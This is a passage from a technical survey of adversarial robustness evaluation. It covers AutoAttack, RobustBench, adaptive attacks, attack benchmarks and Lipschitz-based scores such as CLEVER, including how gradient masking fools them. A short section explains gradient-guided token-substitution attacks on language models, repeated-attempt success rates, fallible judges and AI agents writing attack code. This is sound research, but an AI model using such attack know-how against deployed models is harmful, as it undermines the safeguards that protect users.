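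The evaluator has to combine the attacks image by image, because different attacks may succeed on different images. The combined accuracy can be only slightly lower than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 49.83% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 51.60% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Accuracy is 49.27% if an image counts as correct only when the network classifies it correctly under these two attacks and two weaker ones. Under AutoAttack, it is 48.18%.

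Differences of this size can affect whether a defence seems to work. In the same comparison, an add-on called FTA2C raises the network's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 49.83% to 51.07%, but slightly lowers its accuracy under AutoAttack, from 48.18% to 48.10%.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Two of the four parts are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts PGD's step size during the run. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss soon levels off and extra iterations achieve little. APGD begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole l-infinity range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 networks.

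One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when a model's scores are large. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being another word for the scores. In its basic form, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct label's score, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it at −0.5, so a defender cannot hide the gradient by scaling up the last layer. On one CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradients were almost all zero, APGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with DLR.

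AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which has a slightly different denominator and tries to make the model choose a particular wrong label. It repeats the attack for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. On one network, aiming at specific labels lowered accuracy under attack from 48.41% to 35.93%.

The third part, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the border between the correct label and a wrong one as locally flat, moves the image towards it, and then tries to bring the altered image closer to the original. It uses gradients of the model's scores, so it does not depend on a loss function that may flatten out.

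Square Attack, the last part, uses no gradients. It changes the pixels in randomly placed squares, keeps a change if the model's scores move in the attacker's favour, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on. It queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. Because it makes large random moves, it can cross flat regions where a gradient attack gets no direction.

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each part contributes by switching parts on and off. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three ordinary robust networks and one known to mask its gradients. The table shows the l-infinity results for one ordinary network and the gradient-masking one.

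| Attacks run | Success rate, ordinary robust network | Queries per image, ordinary network | Success rate, masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| Adding targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| Adding FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| Adding Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the ordinary network, FAB and Square Attack used more than three quarters of the queries and found nothing new. Melis and colleagues conclude that these two attacks are not worth running on networks that do not mask their gradients. But an evaluator often does not know in advance whether a new network masks its gradients, and running a gradient-free attack is one of the better ways to find out. The extra queries are therefore reasonable when nobody has tested the defence before.

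### Published defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in every case but one. In that case its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher than the original, which came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts. The drop was more than ten points for 13 networks and more than thirty for eight. They also ran a modified version of the suite on nine cases with randomised defences, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven. The largest drop was from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

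For the 49 networks without random components, Croce and Hein used the same attack settings against every defence. Some of the researchers who proposed the defences had tried to follow published guidelines for testing them but still overestimated their robustness.

None of the four attacks would have been reliable alone. For each attack, the table shows the network on which it fell furthest behind the best of the other three.

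| Attack | Accuracy it left | Accuracy under the best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 71.43% | 0.53% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | 32.34% | 20.44% |

An evaluator who attacked only with the cross-entropy loss would have rated the first network as one of the most robust ever built. Targeted APGD was the most dependable attack, but in its worst case it missed adversarial examples on nearly 12% of images, which Square Attack found.

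The corrections were modest for the networks of Mądry and colleagues, from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy on the MNIST network to 88.56%, while each version of APGD reduced it only to 90.57%. Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest attack on all nine MNIST networks. Tramèr and Boneh had found PGD much stronger than Boundary Attack++ in l-infinity on networks of the same design, which seemed to show that gradients worked well there. But Square Attack, which also uses no gradients, was stronger than APGD, so comparing PGD with a single gradient-free attack is not enough to rule out gradient masking.

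The combined bound is tight for another MNIST network. Its developers had proved a certified accuracy of 93.32% and reported 96.38% under their own attack. AutoAttack reduced the second figure to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must therefore lie between 93.32% and 93.96%, a range of 64 images out of 10,000. We know that AutoAttack was nearly exact on this network only because of the proof. On a network without a certificate, the same 93.96% could be far above the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack.

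### The RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as an attempt to track real progress. The table gives the leading entries in May 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories.

| Dataset and limit | Accuracy on original images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
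| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is almost 30 points above AutoAttack's result for Mądry and colleagues' network. Since both come from nearly the same test, the gap is good evidence of progress against l-infinity changes. But the leading network is far larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images, so better training methods account for only part of the gain.

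RobustBench can rely on a fixed suite because it limits which defences may enter. In general, a network must have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, behave the same way on every run, and contain no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, although they make an exception for those with provable guarantees. The rules exclude many of the designs on which AutoAttack would be least trustworthy, so its good record on the leaderboard is weak evidence of its accuracy on excluded designs, such as a defence that adds random noise.

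All four attacks search the same perturbation set, so adding more like them does not test other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues give the example of artificial fog, which is not optimised to fool the networks. In heavy fog, a normally trained CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of 1,000 images correctly. A network with 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack classified only 31.1% correctly, and another with 53.42% classified 22.0%. Adversarial training improves average accuracy over a wider collection of image corruptions, but an AutoAttack score cannot show which corruptions reduce accuracy more after that training.

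### Attacks made for one defence

A fixed suite of attacks is public, so developers can keep adjusting a defence until its attacks fail. They may do this unintentionally by publishing the version that scored best. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. The attacker works out which step stops the standard attacks, then changes the loss, the gradient or the search to get round it. Adaptive attacks often use BPDA, which replaces an operation's unusable gradient with a usable one.

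Testing with a different attack can erase an apparent gain in robustness, as happened with a RobustBench entry called MeanSparse. It takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average. RobustBench listed it in April 2026 with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.71% for the network without the operation. APGD combined with BPDA lowered MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's figure.

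This removes the evidence that the addition improved robustness, but it does not prove that the addition made the network less robust. Both figures are upper bounds, and the lower one comes from an attack designed for that network, while the other comes from the standard suite. The leaderboard now ranks entries by the best known accuracy, which is more cautious, but results from the standard suite continue to circulate. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison published in July, still gives MeanSparse 62.12% on ImageNet, although the best known figure had fallen to 58.92% by May.

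An adaptive attack is not necessarily a strong one. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined recent defences whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests, and broke many of them with new adaptive attacks. The result depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and inventors have little incentive to keep attacking their own defence once it has survived a few attempts. RobustBench notes that adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. It treats them as a complement to AutoAttack and accepts new ones from outside researchers. Using both is sensible because AutoAttack makes entries comparable, while an adaptive attack is more likely to expose a particular entry's weakness.

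### Hundreds of attacks from the same parts

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond a handful of attacks by splitting well-known ones into interchangeable parts and recombining them systematically. The parts include four loss functions, three ways of weighting the input features, three norms and four optimisers. Each attack can also use or omit a random starting point, and use or omit a change of variables that keeps pixels in the valid range. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

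Many of the new combinations did better than the familiar ones. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured how large a change each attack needed to push a network's accuracy below 1%. PGD ranked 49th of the 192 l-infinity attacks, needing a normalised change of 0.29, compared with 0.22 for the best. In l2, the best attack needed about half as large a change as Carlini and Wagner's. The ranking varied with the norm, the dataset and whether the network had adversarial training, and no attack was best throughout. The seven datasets included phishing websites, network intrusions and malware as well as images.

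They therefore compared each attack with a hypothetical one that always matches the best result in the collection. For each size of change, they took the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks produced, and joined these points into a curve. The closer an attack's own curve is to this one, the better the attack. They state that "optimal" is relative to the attacks they tried, since true robust accuracy may be lower than the combined curve by an unknown amount.

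The 576 attacks are less varied than their number suggests, because they all use the model's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how each input feature affects each score. If those slopes are zero in the region an attack has to cross, changing the loss or the optimiser may not help. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network has such regions in l2, where the Boundary Attack did far better than PGD. Adding an attack that uses different information can therefore do more to detect masking than adding hundreds that use the same gradients.

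*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks attacks in a similar way. AttackBench runs 102 attack implementations against the same nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with the same limit on forward and backward passes. It draws a curve of accuracy against ε for each implementation and a combined curve from the best results of all of them. The area between the two curves determines a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the implementation matched the best result at every ε. AttackBench then ranks the implementations by their average score over the networks.

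The scores can differ widely between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A paper that says only that it "used APGD" therefore leaves out information readers need.

An attack's AttackBench score can also fall even if the attack hasn't changed, because a newly added attack lowers the combined curve. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, all of them can score close to 1. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy is 30% at every ε in the tested range and all the attacks leave it at 50%. Each attack then matches the combined curve perfectly but overestimates robustness by 20 points. Exact solvers can detect this error on small networks, and adding one to the benchmark would tie a perfect score to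 the true robust accuracy of those networks.

### Whether AutoAttack is attack-agnostic

Some researchers describe these suites in terms that suggest they give more than an upper bound on robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) write in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that the many broken defences showed the need for "rigorous, attack-agnostic benchmarks", and that AutoAttack met this need.

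AutoAttack can be called attack-agnostic in the sense that it uses the same procedure for every defence and its user does not have to choose an attack or tune its settings. "Defence-agnostic" would be a clearer term for this, because the definition and computation of an attack-agnostic measure do not depend on any attack algorithm, and an AutoAttack score depends on four. On Melis and colleagues' masked network, removing Square Attack lowered the success rate from 86.5% to 75.6%, though the network and the perturbation set stayed the same.

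A varied suite of attacks protects against a weakness in any one attack, works on networks as large as the evaluator can run, and provides an altered image for every failure it reports. But its score may need revising whenever someone finds a better attack. A measure that uses no attack avoids this problem, and if it comes with a proof, it can also give a lower bound on robust accuracy. However, it provides no example of a failure, and it may be loose or rely on an unreliable estimate. Neither kind of measure covers changes outside the set or distribution named in its definition.

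Yu and colleagues trained CIFAR networks with different activation functions, the non-linear operations between layers, and varied how sharply these functions curve. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the function's maximum second derivative was between about 4 and 10. They explain this through the shape of the training loss. But curvature might also affect how easily gradient attacks can search a network. Three of AutoAttack's four parts use gradients, so some of the trend could come from the attacks rather than from differences in robustness. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Comparing certified bounds or exact results on small networks would test more directly whether the trend reflects robustness.

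Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on robust ImageNet networks and found that networks that did well against AutoAttack generally did well against these attacks too. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time on an undefended network and 2.17% on a network with a simple adversarial training defence from 2020. This is some evidence that networks which withstand AutoAttack also withstand other attacks, but most of the attacks tested had less information than AutoAttack, so a network that resists AutoAttack should usually resist them.

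In the same experiments, Djilani and colleagues replaced the undefended substitute models with robust ones, and the success rates of transfer attacks rose by 6.49 percentage points on average. For one attack on the most robust networks, the rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Transfer results therefore depend on which models the attacker can use, and a published defence can help attackers against similar networks.

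### Text and the limits of the gradient

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot move part of the way between them. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. A gradient attack can use it to estimate the effect of replacing token a with token b:

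change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient at token a. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from a to b, which can be a long distance.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Let the loss be L(z) = z − z², with the current token at z = 0, where the slope is 1. One candidate token lies at z = 2 and another at z = 0.5. Based on the gradient, they should raise the loss by 2 and 0.5, so an attacker who trusted this estimate would choose the token at z = 2. But that swap lowers the loss by 2, while the other raises it by 0.25.

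The relaxed problem lets the embedding take any value, so its maximum is at 0.5 even if no token exists there. In that case, the attacker has found a weakness that no text can reach. A success in the relaxed problem is therefore not an adversarial example until the attacker has converted it into real tokens and confirmed that it still works by running the model again. A proof that no relaxed input within the limits succeeds would also hold for text, because the relaxed inputs include every allowed text. A failed gradient search does not prove that no such input exists.

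Trying every text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ ways to fill 20 positions. Attackers can use gradients to narrow down the candidates and then test those on the model, or search without gradients by rewriting the text and observing the model's response. As with images, a suite that includes both approaches gives a better upper bound on robustness than either alone.

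Language models that write free text often choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If instead 1% of requests succeed every time and the others never do, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. An evaluator cannot distinguish these two cases with one attempt per request, and so has to report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

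The other problem is deciding what counts as a success. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a person, a set of rules or another language model has to judge whether a written answer does what the attacker wanted. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 answers are real successes, and that the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of the other answers as successes. The judge then counts 18 real successes and 49 false ones, giving a success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. If 600 answers are real successes, the same judge counts 540 of them and 20 false ones, giving 56% instead of 60%.

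When a fallible judge decides whether an attack succeeded, measured robustness may not be an upper bound on the model's true robustness. The judge can count failed attacks as successes and push the figure below the true value, which cannot happen when success is checked against a correct label. These false successes can accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless answer with an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts produce at least one false success for about 63% of the requests on which every attempt fails. A stronger attack and a judge that counts answers as successes more readily can therefore change the score in the same way. Two published success rates are comparable only if the evaluators used the same judge and the same number of attempts, or checked a sample of the answers by hand and corrected for the errors.

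### AI agents that carry out the attacks

Attacking a model is now partly automated. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a framework that checks for gradient masking and then runs attacks in three norms, and evaluates it on ten RobustBench networks. One of the checks compares white-box with black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15. Tramèr and Boneh's results for networks trained on all three norms show that such a check can miss masking if it compares only average accuracies.

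AI agents can also write the attack code themselves. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language models a medical prediction model, patient data and a security audit specification that described the algorithms in pseudocode but included no working code. Each agent had to program an FGSM attack, a simplified boundary attack, a test of whether the medical model reveals whose records it was trained on, and a measure of how well its predicted probabilities match real outcomes. The agent then had to combine the results into a single score.

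Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of its runs correctly for a total of $12, and GPT-4.1 did the same for $8. GPT-4o completed 11 of its 18 runs correctly, and its total was $27. A correct audit by either of the first two models thus cost less than a dollar, although it would take a person considerable programming time.

An agent's result counted as correct if it agreed with a reference solution, which does not measure the strength of the attacks. Some of the medical models had been trained on FGSM examples, and FGSM was the audit's only gradient attack. Mądry and colleagues had found that such training can produce a network that withstands FGSM but not PGD. An agent can carry out an audit perfectly and still give a vulnerable model a high score if the specification calls for a weak attack. The agents in Eniolade's experiment also did not have to choose an attack or invent a new one, so the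 experiment tests only part of what an adaptive evaluation requires.

Even so, faster programming with AI agents weakens the main practical argument for relying on a fixed suite, which is that adaptive attacks take too much time. An evaluator could ask an agent to implement several attacks suited to each new defence, keep AutoAttack as the common baseline, and report the worst result for each image. A developer could use the same agent to adjust the defence until the agent's attacks fail, so the final test would need attacks that the developer had not used. The result would also depend on which agent ran the test, its instructions and how long it worked.

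## Scores computed from a model's sensitivity, without running an attack

A sensitivity score measures how fast a model's output can change around an input. If the output changes too slowly to reach a different label within the allowed distance, every attack within that distance must fail, including attacks not yet invented. The evaluator needs to know how far the chosen label's score is ahead of the others and how fast the output can change anywhere within that distance. One run of the model gives the lead, but finding the maximum rate of change requires a separate search. Most disputes about these scores concern how well that search can be done.

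### A lower bound from the margin and the slope

Suppose a model labels an image x₀ as c, and let j be any other label. The function g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) is the score of c minus the score of j. Its value at the original image, g(x₀), is the margin over j, and an attacker who wants the label j has to reduce g to zero.

Let L be the local Lipschitz constant of g in a ball of radius R around x₀. By definition, g cannot change by more than L times the distance moved, so for every δ in the ball

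|g(x₀ + δ) − g(x₀)| ≤ L‖δ‖

and therefore

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x₀)/L, so no change smaller than this ratio can make j overtake c. The smallest such ratio over all the wrong labels is a lower bound on the minimum distortion. If it exceeds R, the guarantee extends only to R, because L applies only within the ball.

For a smooth function, L is the largest gradient norm in the ball. If the input change is measured in l2, the gradient is also measured in l2. For l-infinity changes, the gradient is measured in l1, and for l1 changes, by its largest absolute entry. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, −4), whose gradient is the same everywhere, the bound equals the exact minimum distortion in all three norms. Weng and colleagues prove that the bound also holds for ReLU networks, whose slope jumps at corners,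 because a straight line between two points crosses only finitely many corners.

For a deep network, the bound depends on finding the steepest slope in the ball. With a margin of 2 and a steepest slope of 5, the guarantee is 2/5 = 0.4. If the evaluator has missed a spot in the ball where the slope is 50, the true guarantee is only 2/50 = 0.04. The image may well resist larger changes than that. If the steep spot is the only one and is at most 0.01 across, crossing it lowers the margin by at most 0.5, and removing the remaining 1.5 at a slope of 5 takes a further change of 0.3. The bound ignores the spot's size because it uses only the steepest slope.

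*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing L exactly is NP-complete. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove that, under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic problems, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. They also give an exact algorithm, but it takes exponential time in the worst case and is practical only for small networks.

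Sampling takes much less computation, but it can overstate the guarantee. The steepest slope in a sample can never exceed the steepest slope in the ball, so dividing the margin by the sampled slope gives a figure at least as large as the true guarantee. A safe guarantee needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that, without sampling every point, a statistician can construct a lower confidence bound on such a constant but cannot estimate an upper bound.

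### How CLEVER estimates the slope

CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, tries to correct for this by extrapolating beyond the sample. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, lists it among the methods for estimating the constant. For one image and one wrong label j, Weng and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius 5 around the image and compute the size of g's gradient at each.
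2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradients and leaves 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate, and cap the result at 5.

If the attacker may aim for any wrong label, the evaluator repeats the procedure for each one and keeps the lowest score.

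The fourth step relies on a theorem from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. When the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after suitable rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family is the one with a finite upper limit, which suits slopes that cannot grow without bound. Its distribution function is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a

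where b and c set its scale and shape, and a is the endpoint. G(y) is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most y. The fitted endpoint can lie above every slope in the sample, which is how CLEVER can allow for slopes that it has not seen.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test. On all 11 of their networks, the reverse Weibull shape passed for at least 93% of images, and on most networks it passed for nearly all of them. The curve therefore describes the 500 maxima well, but its endpoint could still be wrong, because the maxima don't include slopes too rare to appear in any batch.

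The theorem also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece. With enough samples, the maximum equals the largest value, so its distribution concentrates at a single point instead of approaching one of the three families. If there are very many pieces, a smooth curve may still be a good approximation, but the steepest piece can be so small that no sample lands in it, and its slope may not be predictable from neighbouring pieces.

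On a graphics card of the time, one batch of 1,024 samples took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, so the full 500 batches take about 74 minutes for one image and one wrong label. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score, and they advise users to add batches until the score stabilizes. A stable score can still be wrong, because every batch may miss the same steep region.

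### Agreement with attacks, and violations

A successful attack can show that a CLEVER score is too high. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the minimum distortion is at most 0.5, so a score of 0.6 can't be a lower bound. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the distortions found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and by an iterative version of FGSM. The table gives average l2 results for some of their networks when the attack had to produce the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

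| Network | Change found by Carlini and Wagner's attack | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.377 | 1.257 |
| MNIST, same with defensive distillation | 2.644 | 1.532 |
| MNIST, same with bounded ReLU | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.836 | 0.156 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.628 | 0.524 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.767 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.837 | 0.617 |

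Most of the average scores are below the average distance at which the attack succeeded, as they should be. An older estimator, which measures the slope between pairs of random points, did far worse. It gave 9.947 for the first network in the table, more than four times the distance at which the attack succeeded.

These exceptions are serious because CLEVER is meant to be a lower bound. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's l2 distance for 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the easiest target. On the other two ImageNet networks, the share was never above 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the differences on Inception-v3 as fairly small, but on some smaller networks even the average difference was large. For a simple CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the easiest target, the mean score was 0.599, although the attack needed a distance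 of only 0.262.

The bounded-ReLU network shows how this can mislead someone choosing a defence. A bounded ReLU stops rising above a set value, so it is flat at both ends. Adding it raised the CLEVER score from 1.257 to 3.312, which would mean the network had become more than twice as robust, but the distance found by the attack fell slightly. Because of the flat parts, the samples may have missed steep slopes. This was also the only small network whose score still changed noticeably as the number of batches grew. For this and the other small networks, though, the scores for attacks that may choose any wrong label stayed below the attack distances on average.

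In the l-infinity norm, no ImageNet image had a score above the attack's distance, but the scores were several times smaller than those distances. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may mean a stronger attack exists. It may also mean that the Lipschitz bound is loose, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

A more direct check would compare CLEVER's estimate with a range that is certain to contain the steepest slope. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) describes an algorithm that finds such a range for the maximum of a function by repeatedly splitting the input region into boxes and discarding those that cannot contain the maximum. But each split turns an n-dimensional box into 2ⁿ smaller ones, so the method is impractical for an image with thousands of pixel values.

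### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed how to hide a fragile network from CLEVER by putting a staircase function in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

Here ceil rounds up to the next whole number. The function rounds each pixel to one of the values an 8-bit image can hold, so it hardly affects the network's answers. But the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random points almost surely miss. CLEVER therefore measures a slope of zero and rates the network as highly robust.

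A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a defender of CLEVER could object that the theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance that a finite sample finds one arbitrarily small.

The ramps have to be extremely narrow for this to work on a whole image. In Goodfellow's illustration, each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, so at a random point about 157 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would be on a ramp, and CLEVER would detect substantial slope. It would still underestimate the maximum, which occurs only where many pixels are on ramps at once. For 512,000 samples of 784 pixels to miss every ramp, each ramp would have to take up well under one part in 400 million of its step. Just above 0.5, a step contains only about 66,000 distinct 32-bit floating-point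 values, so a ramp that narrow would be a jump in 32-bit arithmetic.

Goodfellow also points out that computers round every number, so any function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps, and no real network meets the theory's conditions exactly. Sigmoid units, an older type of neuron with an S-shaped response, can saturate until their slope rounds to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

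### The reply from CLEVER's inventors

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered that CLEVER is a white-box tool for designers who know how their network processes an input. A designer who knows about a staircase can use BPDA, which replaces the staircase's useless gradient with a smooth substitute. They added that CLEVER uses the network's raw outputs, and so avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities. It also samples points far from the image, which helps it escape a small flat region around the image.

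They tested BPDA on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two input transformations. With the easiest target, the mean score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when the input kept only three bits per colour, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, which fits the earlier finding by Athalye and colleagues that similar defences could be completely defeated. BPDA therefore prevents the falsely high score that Goodfellow predicted when the staircase function is known.

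Using BPDA does not restore the guarantee. The theorem requires the slope of the complete system, but BPDA supplies only the slope of the classifier that receives the quantized input. Keeping three bits of an 8-bit colour value turns 63 into 32 and leaves 64 unchanged, so raising a pixel by one level can raise the classifier's input by 32. BPDA treats this as a change of one. The score could therefore be much too high for an image with many pixels next to a threshold.

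Using raw scores removes saturation only at the output. The sigmoid units in Goodfellow's example are inside the network and can still saturate. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", so users have to detect that failure themselves.

The reply also introduces a second-order score for networks smooth enough to have second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. Let γ be the margin, b the size of the gradient at the original image, and a the largest size of the Hessian anywhere in the ball. Then

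g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖²

and the right-hand side reaches zero at

‖δ‖ = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

With γ = 2, b = 3 and a = 4, this is (−3 + √25)/4 = 0.5. The evaluator can compute b exactly, since it concerns a single point, but has to estimate a, the largest curvature, by sampling and fitting, as with the steepest slope before. If the samples missed a spot with a curvature of 400, the true guarantee would be about 0.09.

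On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, neither version was consistently better. The second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up label, but for only 24% when the target was random. All the average scores were below the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### Steep regions that random points miss

BPDA helps with an obstacle that the designer knows about, but not with a network that is smooth, computes its gradients correctly and is steep in a small part of the ball. Goodfellow's general objection still holds for such a network.

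In high dimensions, a part of the ball can be small in volume without being narrow. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) includes a formula that makes this precise. Take a function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length s, whose own rate of change is at most K, and suppose that it rises to a height h somewhere in the cube but is not positive elsewhere. The chance that n random points find any of the raised part can be as low as

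1 − (1 − (2h/(Ks))ᵈ)ⁿ

The raised part is 2h/(Ks) times as wide as the cube. If the function is the amount by which the network's slope exceeds its usual level, the formula gives the probability of detecting a steep region. For 784 pixels and a region 90% as wide as the cube, the probability of detecting it with 512,000 points is below one in 10³⁰.

The location of the samples is a further difficulty. CLEVER draws its points uniformly from the ball, and nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and an l2 radius of 5, only about one point in 7.6 million lies within 4.9 of the image, so a full run has roughly a 6.5% chance of sampling even one. The attack found its adversarial examples at an average distance of about 2.4. On ImageNet, practically every sample lies within 0.001 of the surface, while the adversarial examples are less than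 1 away from the image. The estimate therefore depends on slopes measured far beyond the region an attacker has to cross. A smaller radius would bring the samples closer to the image, but nearly all of them would still be near the surface of the smaller ball.

CLEVER samples slopes at points away from the input, which can occasionally be an advantage. The threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept PGD from finding l2 adversarial examples, because the slope is zero for any pixel below 0.3. A random change of l2 size 5 alters a typical pixel by about 0.18 and would lift about one black pixel in twenty above 0.3, so CLEVER would measure some slope there. With a radius of 2, the limit that Tramèr and Boneh used, hardly any pixel would cross 0.3. Whether the score detected this masking would therefore depend on the sampling radius, which is not a property of the network.

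Other methods, such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), compute a proven upper bound on the slope. Unlike an estimate, this bound can be combined with the margin to certify robustness.

### A score from Fisher information

Some newer scores give up the guarantee and aim only to rank networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure how quickly a network's predicted probabilities change at the original image. They use the Fisher information matrix

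F(x) = E[∇ₓ log p(y|x) · ∇ₓ log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y, and E is the average over labels, weighted by those same probabilities. For a small change δ, the quantity ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The largest eigenvalue of F, called its spectral norm, corresponds to the direction in which the probabilities change fastest. A lower norm is supposed to mean a more robust network.

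With two labels, the norm has a simple form:

‖F‖ = p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖²

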